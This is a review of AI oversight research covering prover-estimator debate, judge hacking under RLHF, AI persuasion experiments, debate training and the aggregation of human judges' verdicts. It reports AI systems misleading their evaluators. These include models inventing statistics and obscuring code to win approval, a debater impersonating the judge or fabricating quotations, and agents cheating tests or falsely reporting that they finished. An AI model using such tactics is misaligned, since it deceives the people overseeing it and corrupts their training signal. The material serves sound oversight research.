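Suppose Alice defends a false claim by dividing it into four subclaims. She knows that exactly one is false but not which. Bob doesn't know either, so he says that one of the four is false and that each is 75% likely to be true. If Alice bets that 75% is too low for some subclaim, she gains 0.25 when it is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she bets that 75% is too high. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim, and he would have guessed correctly through four rounds in only one debate in 256. Under the new rules, Alice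 can expect to gain only if she knows something that Bob doesn't, so not knowing where the flaw is no longer helps her.

Bob has to describe how the subclaims depend on one another because the separate percentages would be misleading on their own. If the four claims were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, there would be a 32% chance that all of them were true, but Bob knows that at least one is false. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same problem, and told honest debaters to state how likely each claim was given the opponent's other claims.

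The theorem shows that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a set of probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth and that take not much more computation than her strategy. It doesn't give him a usable way to find them, because the procedure in the proof needs the true answers. Bob would have to learn good estimates through training instead. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Irving added that Bob must have access to the same knowledge as Alice, for instance by being a copy of the same model. Otherwise she could hide a flaw that she knew about and he didn't.

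### Arguments that survive small errors

The new rules make an honest Alice's task harder. Suppose she defends a true claim with ten subclaims that all have to hold. Bob can pretend that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and the main claim 0%. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice can't show a contradiction in that round. Bob is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on any subclaim she might pick.

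Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this damage by requiring *stability*. Suppose each answer to a subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion drawn from those answers has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. When ρ is small, a small chance of error in each answer leads to only a small chance of error in the conclusion.

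They give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 did. The claim fails only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If ten are wrong but we don't know which, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In Alice's argument with ten necessary subclaims, a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

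The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about 1,000 if ρ is 10. But three rounds with ten subclaims each lead to only 1,000 leaves, so when ρ is 10 the method has no advantage over picking leaves at random.

The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem contained an error. A revision dated July 2026 corrects the error by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

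An honest Bob can defeat an unstable argument whether it is false or true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the defeat of true arguments as an error on the side of safety. They also think people should distrust an argument about fuzzy matters if it depends on many imprecise claims all being exactly right. For proofs, which do depend on every step, they suggest having the debaters write a version that a computer can check.

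In software, this would mean a programmer who submits a large change also has to supply tests. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still doubt any single test, but many tests together can make it likely that the program works. If the code is so tangled that neither the programmer nor the reviewer could find a bug, the reviewer can give the programmer's claims low probabilities, and the programmer won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is too low.

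Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. Barnes wrote that the new rules do not solve the physics examples from 2020, because the honest arguments in those examples were long and depended on every step. The original difficulty was to tell such arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not do that. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

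Barnes sees two remaining hopes. One is that the problem is rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most claims or because the truth usually has a short, stable argument. The other is a protocol that can establish whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In the factoring example, they could find a flaw in the proof of the quick test if it had one, so their failure to find one would count in the proof's favour.

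Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But someone then has to decide whether the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving do not know whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could judge this accurately.

### Tests so far

In the first experiment with prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou (2026, *When Debate Fails*) trained small language models as Alice and Bob on questions about long texts and used larger models in place of the human judge. Training barely worked, with Bob's accuracy staying around 60% and Alice's average reward staying near or below zero. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and in a sample debate Bob gave almost every claim a probability close to 50%.

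Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach. Their results are weak evidence for that, because their main model had about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and could not divide up a claim sensibly. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better. The experiments also did not test obfuscated arguments, since the debates were short and none had a deliberately hidden flaw.

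Nobody appears to have published a test of prover-estimator debate with human judges. Irving said in 2025 he hoped to see more debate experiments with people, and more question sets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a requirement that they reach the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline.

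## Outputs selected because people approve of them

The people who built obfuscated arguments at OpenAI were trying to fool a judge, but training can teach an AI system to do this without anyone intending it. As the system tries many outputs and learns to repeat the kinds that win approval, right answers become more common, but so do wrong answers that look right. Winning approval through the judge's errors is called *judge hacking*.

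### How approval collects errors

Suppose 60% of a system's answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of those. Another 36% contain obvious mistakes, and the judge approves 10% of those. The last 4% are wrong but very convincing, and the judge approves 95% of those. Each round of training makes each type of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge approves it.

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judge approves | Wrong answers the judge approves |
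|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 61% | 19% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 92% | 95% |
| 100 | 6% | 95% | 95% |

Training works well at first because it removes the obvious mistakes. But by the third round, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are the convincing ones. The judge therefore approves 94% of wrong answers, up from 19%, despite judging exactly as before. Accuracy then falls while approval keeps rising, so a developer who saw only approval would think the system was still improving.

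The fall happens only because the judge approves convincing wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. If the judge approved 85% of the convincing wrong answers instead of 95%, they would eventually disappear. But a right answer can easily be less appealing than a wrong one, for instance because it is surprising or awkwardly written. On some questions the system may never produce a right answer, and selection then favors the most convincing wrong one.

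Real systems also generalise. If a confident tone wins approval on one question, the system may use it on others, including questions no judge has seen. This is one way that selecting for approval can shift a system's outputs toward those a judge wrongly approves.

### People who checked answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so they used an automatic score during training. To score the answers to questions, they used either a model trained on people's general ratings of chatbots or one trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar texts.

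A program's score depended on whether it passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this score and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each answer against the text. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

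| | Texts, general ratings | Texts, task-specific ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. For programs, people's approval and their wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, which implies that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific ratings, people were wrong about the texts 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

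The freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Training had made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more believable invented evidence, such as statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on testing. One such program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's version passed 58.3% of them.

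Later papers often cited these results as a natural example of models learning to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the training set-up. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually didn't have the information it needed to answer. The scoring models weren't given the text, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

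The critics fixed these problems for the version with general ratings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose with the score. They did not repeat the human trial or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had truncated about 30% of the programming problems. The original team replied that it had withheld the text deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

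The freelancers and students really were fooled, so the figures still show what can happen when a system that can't find the right answer is rewarded for sounding right. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this result. They may also overstate the danger from a system that knows more than its judge, because such a system can often produce a right answer for the judge to approve instead of a wrong one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

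### Programs that practised on a model of people

A program would need an impractical number of trials to find human weaknesses by experimenting on people. So in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to predict how people play simple games. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network's choices, and had new people play against the adversary.

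In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. An adversary decided in advance when each square would pay, and tried to make people favour one of them, the target. Each square had to pay exactly 25 times, so the adversary couldn't reward the target more often. The 157 players still chose the target square 70% of the time. The adversary scheduled that square's rewards for moments when a player was likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards for moments when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

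In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and couldn't see how people responded. Players made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. *Attractor Inversion*, a later re-analysis of these two games, concludes that the adversaries changed people's overall tendencies instead of steering individual choices. It proposes a way to audit reward schedules for this kind of influence.

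These adversaries were designed to steer people, unlike a system that only learns from approval, and preferring one square is different from believing something false. But the experiments show that a program can find human weaknesses by training on an imitation of people, as a language model does when it trains on an automatic score. The imitation wasn't perfect. The adversary got simulated players to choose its target square 76.4% of the time, six percentage points more often than real people.

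Faint changes to an image's pixels can make image-recognition networks mistake one object for another. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested such changes on people. The researchers altered images using a group of networks, with no tuning to people, then showed people two altered versions of the same picture. People had as long as they liked to answer an odd question, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

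With the smallest change, two steps on a brightness scale of 256, 52% of people's choices matched the ones the networks would have made, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network that hadn't been used to make the changes, the figure was 85.3%. The effect on people was small but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change.

People rarely misidentified a single altered picture, even when the alteration was eight times the size of the smallest one used. The faint signal influenced their choice when nothing else in the picture favoured either answer. An irrelevant detail might similarly sway a judge who finds two arguments equally good, although recognising objects is very different from evaluating an argument.

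### Persuasion measured against accuracy

Conversation gives a program more ways to influence people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. The models tried to persuade most of the participants of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made.

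One part of the experiment resembled training on approval. The researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked the one it expected to change the person's mind most. Among models with downloadable weights, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, as much as or more than that of a version of the far larger GPT-4o. On leading commercial models the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the predictor less to choose from.

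Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Selecting replies added only about one claim per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain little of the 2.3-point gain. The predictor was presumably detecting something else that people respond to.

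These figures show that people can find a message more convincing as it becomes less accurate. They don't measure how often people judged wrongly, because a change of political opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. About 40% of GPT-4o's initial effect on opinions remained a month later.

### When people are most easily misled

People went wrong most in the experiments where they had little independent information. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, approval of wrong answers rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. The freelancers had the text in front of them, but they had three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour. In the two-square game, the adversary moved choices 20 points away from an even split, and the players' only information came from rewards that the adversary controlled. The smallest alterations to the images moved choices by two points. These numbers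 measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

None of the experiments varied only the time limit. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures of cats and dogs with larger alterations and no time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of them, compared with 8.9% of the control pictures. More time therefore doesn't always solve the problem. Philosophers' judgments of trolley cases similarly didn't improve when they had to reflect first.

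The amount a person has to check in the available time may matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. After the debaters practised against the AI, it still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about as long as a person would take.

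**Repeated contact.** In a third game by Dezfouli and colleagues, people could invest money with the adversary over ten rounds. Each investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. It repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this strategy by being rewarded for the money it kept.

Judges can also learn from repeated contact with an AI. *When AI Persuades (2026)* tested AI explanations written to make wrong answers seem trustworthy. These explanations worked best when they imitated trustworthy expert communication. People trusted the AI less after repeatedly detecting them, but a run of honest explanations restored their trust. So a system that is usually right could keep a judge's trust despite occasional errors, even if nobody designed it to.

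**Knowledge of the judge.** An adversary does better with a good model of how its target behaves. Dezfouli and colleagues tested two adversaries on their model of people. The one trained against that model won 76.4% of choices, while the one trained against a standard learning algorithm won 58.1%.

Information about a particular person seems less useful for persuading them, at least in political conversations. Giving models details such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion increased the shift in opinion by only about 0.4 points. For the open models, the predictor of what changes people's minds increased the shift by more without those details.

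An AI system may not need psychological tactics to steer people's decisions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 233 people making financial and emotional decisions, and found that an AI with only a hidden aim of steering them could be as effective as one that also used established psychological strategies.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, so knowledge helped only modestly.

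### Training debaters against an AI judge

An opponent who points out convincing mistakes should make judge hacking harder. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using RLAIF, which replaces human feedback with feedback from an AI model. A Gemini model called Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether its final answers were right. In the debate version, a critic called Bob argued against each solution and earned whatever reward Alice lost. The same model played Alice and Bob. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

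Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, much as in the table of 100 training rounds. Alice began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. It reached 77.3% with training directly on the right answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

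But debate also created a new opportunity for judge hacking. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton's group thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also restricts honest critics, who may need space to explain a subtle error. Even with limits, when the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions and easily swayed the judge.

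The reward mattered more than the instructions. One version of Bob's prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them because his reward was higher when Alice lost. A harmless instruction therefore does little to prevent judge hacking. Nor does a harmful instruction necessarily cause it. When Alice's prompt instructed her to give wrong answers, training led her to ignore it and solve the problems, because right answers won more approval.

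Other experiments with AI judges have had mixed results. Wells and colleagues, in concurrent work that Kenton's group discusses, found that debate training raised accuracy but also taught the critic to exploit the judge with false criticisms. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which involved no training, a critic reduced approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the judge checked the work much less often after receiving a critique. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the system to repeat an error, while rejection only withholds a reward.

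All of these judges were AI models. The DeepMind experiment shows that training can exploit the habits of a judge that never changes, and that a restricted opponent can slow this down. It doesn't show that people have the same habits. A person would probably notice a solution made to look as if the judge had written it, and would be suspicious the next time. Unlike the AI judge, people also get tired.

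Favouring length could be a shared weakness, since the AI persuaders did much worse when they had to write less, but that experiment changed speed as well as length. Kenton's group acknowledges that people overseeing a much more capable system could fail in different ways, but adds that older AI models may end up judging newer ones. Kenton's experiment would match that kind of oversight more closely.

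### Whether reviewers would miss errors in AI safety research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies the argument about selection to AI agents that do safety research. The agents' work would help people estimate the chance that the next system is scheming. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that this estimate could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

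They begin by claiming that safety research depends on judgments that people systematically get wrong and can't easily check. As evidence that experts can be wrong together, they cite the nineteenth-century physicists who accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The example supports the possibility of such shared errors, but it doesn't show how often today's safety researchers misjudge their evidence.

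The next step in the argument is that training on human approval concentrates the agents' errors among those that reviewers miss. The arithmetic supports this, but concentrating errors this way doesn't necessarily increase their number. In the example at the start of this section, 12% of the answers the judge approved were wrong before training, but only 8% were wrong after three rounds. Approval had become a better sign of correctness, even though the judge now missed almost every remaining error. It became a worse sign only after much more training. Human researchers also select their work to win reviewers' approval. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on AI agents is greater, but they don't measure the difference.

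The paper cites recent models that behaved badly on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents make such errors, but not that reviewers would miss them. The paper says many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but predicts that this will change as the work becomes harder to verify.

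Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who knew of this mistake could easily check for it, so the danger comes from mistakes nobody has thought of. Agents could also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and the persuasion experiments give some reason to worry about that.

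The last step in the argument is that researchers can't correct these errors by trial and error, because acting on an overly optimistic estimate could mean releasing a dangerous system. This is convincing for the final decision to release, but less so for the research leading up to it, because people can rerun an experiment or try a safety method on a weaker model that can do little harm. But they can't safely test whether those results still hold for a much more capable system, and the argument is strongest on that point.

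Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to test their concerns. Agents could try to reproduce research completed after their training data ends, so that evaluators already know the right conclusions. In another experiment, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help, which would measure how many errors reviewers miss. To test whether AI-written research is harder to check than human research, the same reviewers would also need to check papers with errors that people had made.

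## Combining the verdicts of several judges

An oversight scheme can ask several people the same question. It can then take the majority's answer, give more weight to the judges who are surest, or let the judges discuss the question before they decide. Voting removes errors that differ from judge to judge. Discussion can also correct an error that most of the judges share, but only if someone can explain the mistake to the rest.

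### When a majority beats one judge

Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens 76% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time. Under these assumptions, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge only if each judge is right more than half the time.

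Independence is hard to achieve because the same questions tend to mislead everyone. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time on 60% of questions, but only 35% of the time on the other 40%, which contain a trap. Their average accuracy is still 65%, but voting improves it much less than it would if their errors were independent.

| Judges voting | Each right 65% of the time on every question | Each right 45% of the time on every question | 65% on average, with traps |
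|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 41% | 68% |
| 25 | 94% | 31% | 62% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

In the last column, a very large panel gets every ordinary question right and every trap question wrong. Adding judges beyond the first few makes the panel worse. A developer who knew only that judges average 65% could not tell whether a panel of 25 would score 94% or 62%.

Training an AI system on approval could make this worse by producing more traps. If traps made up 60% of the questions, a single judge would be right 55% of the time and a panel of 25 only 44%.

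Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, found a similar limit on accuracy when Mechanical Turk workers answered 20 questions that earlier workers had found difficult. The vote settled after three or four workers, and adding more never raised accuracy above 65%, because the majority was wrong on the remaining questions.

### Giving some votes more weight

A scheme can give some judges' votes more weight than others. If judges are independent and well calibrated, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability *p* is the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

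Suppose one judge is 90% sure the answer is yes, while two others are each 60% sure it is no. The majority verdict is no. But if yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the first judge's opinion makes the odds 9 to 1 for yes. Each of the other two opinions multiplies those odds by two-thirds, which leaves 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of yes.

But if the first judge is right only 65% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, the chance of yes drops to 45%, and the majority's answer of no is more likely to be right. How well weighting by confidence works therefore depends on the judges' calibration, which varied from one debate trial to another. Ought's strictest setting was an extreme form of this weighting, because one judge's strong doubt could decide the outcome.

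UK AISI distinguishes between giving less weight to choices a person is unsure about and giving less weight to people who are poorly calibrated in general, and lists both as open questions for AI training. To give a person less weight, a developer first has to measure their calibration on questions with known answers.

A program can also estimate each judge's reliability without known answers, from how often the judge agrees with the others. This method, called expectation maximization, raised accuracy on the 20 hard questions from 58% to 64%. It does little about a trap, because when most judges make the same mistake, the program rates the judges who made it as reliable.

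### Answers that one person can show to the others

A vote discards the judges' reasons, which sometimes contain the solution. The standard example is a card problem devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards must be turned over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, although nothing behind it could break the rule.

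Few people solve this alone. In a 1998 study by the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil, 70% to 80% of participants solved it when they discussed it in small groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. Maciejovsky and Budescu reported in 2007 that 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved it, and Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016.

Voting would have made these results worse. If each of five people has a 20% chance of solving the problem, a majority will be right only 6% of the time. In a discussion, one person who sees the answer can ask the others to imagine a vowel behind the 7, and they can check it for themselves. Moshman and Geil concluded that their groups succeeded by reasoning together, not by copying each other or giving in to pressure.

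Some groups probably also worked out an answer that no member had at the start. If 9% of people can solve the problem alone, a group needs eight members to have an even chance of including one of them. Smaller groups that succeed half the time are therefore doing better than they would if they succeeded only when a member could solve the problem alone.

The answers to the card problem and the puzzle about Paul, Linda and John are *demonstrable*, meaning that someone who has the answer can prove it to the others using facts and rules they already accept. Many oversight questions don't have demonstrable answers. A judge who thinks an untried hospital plan is unacceptable may have no proof to offer, and a group that lacks a fact can't always work it out by reasoning. Schaekermann (2018) points out that earlier research on deliberation among crowd workers had mostly assumed that every disagreement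 could be resolved.

On questions between these extremes, people can give useful reasons but no proof. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then talked in groups of five for a minute and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual ones.

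Talking makes the errors of people in the same group more alike, which would normally make averaging their answers less useful. In this study, the groups didn't hear each other, so errors could still cancel out between groups. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions where a group can easily judge whether its choice is right and nobody votes strategically. An oversight scheme could copy this design by dividing its judges into several small, separate groups instead of one large one.

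### Crowd workers who exchange arguments

For the difficult questions in Drapeau and colleagues' experiments, participants had to decide whether a sentence supports the claim that a person has lived in a particular place. Under the official rules, surprisingly, a sentence that calls someone the president of Botswana is enough to conclude that he has lived there, but a sentence that says someone works in a city is not enough to conclude that he has lived in that city.

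In one experiment, 51 workers answered ten of these questions and were right 59% of the time. Another 116 also wrote their reasons, read an argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their answers. They were right 71% of the time. They were already right 66% of the time before reading any opposing argument, so having to justify an answer may account for more than half of the improvement. The researchers could not rule out that the two groups contained different kinds of workers. The researchers also picked the opposing arguments from the workers who were most accurate on the other questions, which requires knowing the answers to those questions.

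Arguments can also mislead people. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. More skilful arguments, written by the researchers, changed workers' answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be toward the right answer.

The researchers therefore looked for workers who were harder to fool, selecting those whose written reasons scored above the median on a readability formula for at least four of five test questions. These workers were right 78% of the time after reading opposing arguments, compared with 71% for all workers. The formula measures the length of words and sentences, not logic, so workers who knew about it could easily cheat. With this selection, the complete system reached 84%, compared with 58% for a majority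 vote that cost the same.

However, the right answer to all 20 questions was yes, so any procedure that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their scores, even if it did not improve their judgment. A fairer test would have included just as many difficult questions whose answer was no.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) reused the 20 questions, added three more, and replaced the written arguments with live chat. Its software paired workers who disagreed, so each could respond to the other's actual mistake. Chat raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading a single prepared argument raised it by 6.8. The chat groups included 38 workers and the comparison group only 12. All of them had first passed a quiz on the rules and learned to recognise a well-supported argument.

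Of the workers who changed their answers, 79% did so because an argument convinced them and 18% because they had misunderstood a rule. But each chat took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, while reconsidering after reading one argument took 14 seconds.

The gain was even larger on a word game. Workers saw several candidate words and had to choose one that was related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a simple version, the candidates are *business*, *card* and *knot*, the positive clues are *suit* and *tie*, and the negative clues are *corporation* and *speed*. The answer is *card*, because *business* is related to *corporation* and a *knot* is a unit of speed.

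Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% with discussion. With 12 workers and seven questions, one wrong answer out of 84 would give the higher figure. Chen and colleagues had written the questions so that each had a single best answer and a clear argument against every alternative. The result is good evidence that discussion works on questions whose answers can be demonstrated, but little evidence about whether it works on others.

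Workers in these chats met several partners and sometimes passed on what an earlier one had told them. One explained that they had also favoured *window* until someone pointed out that bridge is a card game. Correct arguments can spread through a group this way, but so can persuasive wrong ones. The workers' answers are then no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who answered separately.

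### Several judges of the same debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared voting, weighted voting and discussion among people who had read AI debates. The paper includes results from 507 people. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. For example, participants had to say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and decided they were not viable.

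Participants first said which of two opposing general claims they believed, such as that someone had or had not built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half held the true belief. All participants then answered the specific question and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. In the consultancy condition, participants instead questioned a single copy that defended one of the answers. Nobody was allowed to look anything up.

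| Condition | Accuracy at the start | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
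| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only the gains for debate alone and for the two kinds of voting were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons.

The groups' gains are hard to compare because they started at different levels of accuracy. The 92 people in the debate condition began at 41.3%, worse than guessing, so they had more errors to correct than the 80 in the consultancy condition. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that could be due to chance with groups of this size.

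The changes of mind are more informative. After a debate, people corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers (35%) and gave up 4 of their 38 right ones (11%). After a consultancy, they corrected 41% of their wrong answers but gave up 44% of their right ones, so their changes of mind were no better than random. If the debate group had started at 51% correct and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have finished at 63%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

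People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate alone first, just as the debate group did, but before any discussion they had gained only 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across the three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16 points from the debate condition alone.

**Voting.** Carro and colleagues took 216 judges from the same three conditions and later sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. No actual vote took place, so they worked out how each group would have voted before and after reading the debate. The rise from 43.1% to 62.5% therefore measures the effect of the debate on the votes, not the effect of voting instead of asking one person.

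The benefit of voting itself looks much smaller. Across the three conditions, a single judge was right about 58.6% of the time after a debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved, so voting added about four points. Before the debate, single judges were right slightly less than half of the time, and voting seems to have lowered accuracy, as expected when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

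Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, the most of any method but only two more than simple voting. It was also two groups ahead before the debate, so both methods improved by the same amount. The weights were the judges' stated confidence, and when these are simply added, two people who are 60% sure still outvote one who is 90% sure.

Voting did not reliably correct a misconception that most of a group shared. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had begun with the true general belief, but only 41.7% of the time where most had begun with the false one. The latter figure was up from 19.4% before the debate, but it was still below half, so adding more people with the same misconception would probably have made the majority right less often.

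After reading the debate, some participants discussed it in online rooms of two to four people for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Of the 127 people, six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

This result is very different from those on the card problem and the word game, most likely because nobody in the room could demonstrate the answer. Everyone had read the same debate, few knew anything else about the topic, and none could check a source. Unlike the crowd workers, they also had no written rules to cite. The software that arranged the workers' chats only paired people who disagreed, while the people in some of these rooms may have had little to argue about. Psychologists who study argument expect discussion to help when people disagree, and to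 make them surer of their existing view when they don't.

Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one side. That is three more right answers out of 105, which could easily be chance.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A scheme can also act only on the verdicts its judges are sure of and send the rest for further checking. Carro and colleagues tried this with people who had read a debate on the question they were judging. Overall, their verdicts were right 61.3% of the time. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time, and those with at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time.

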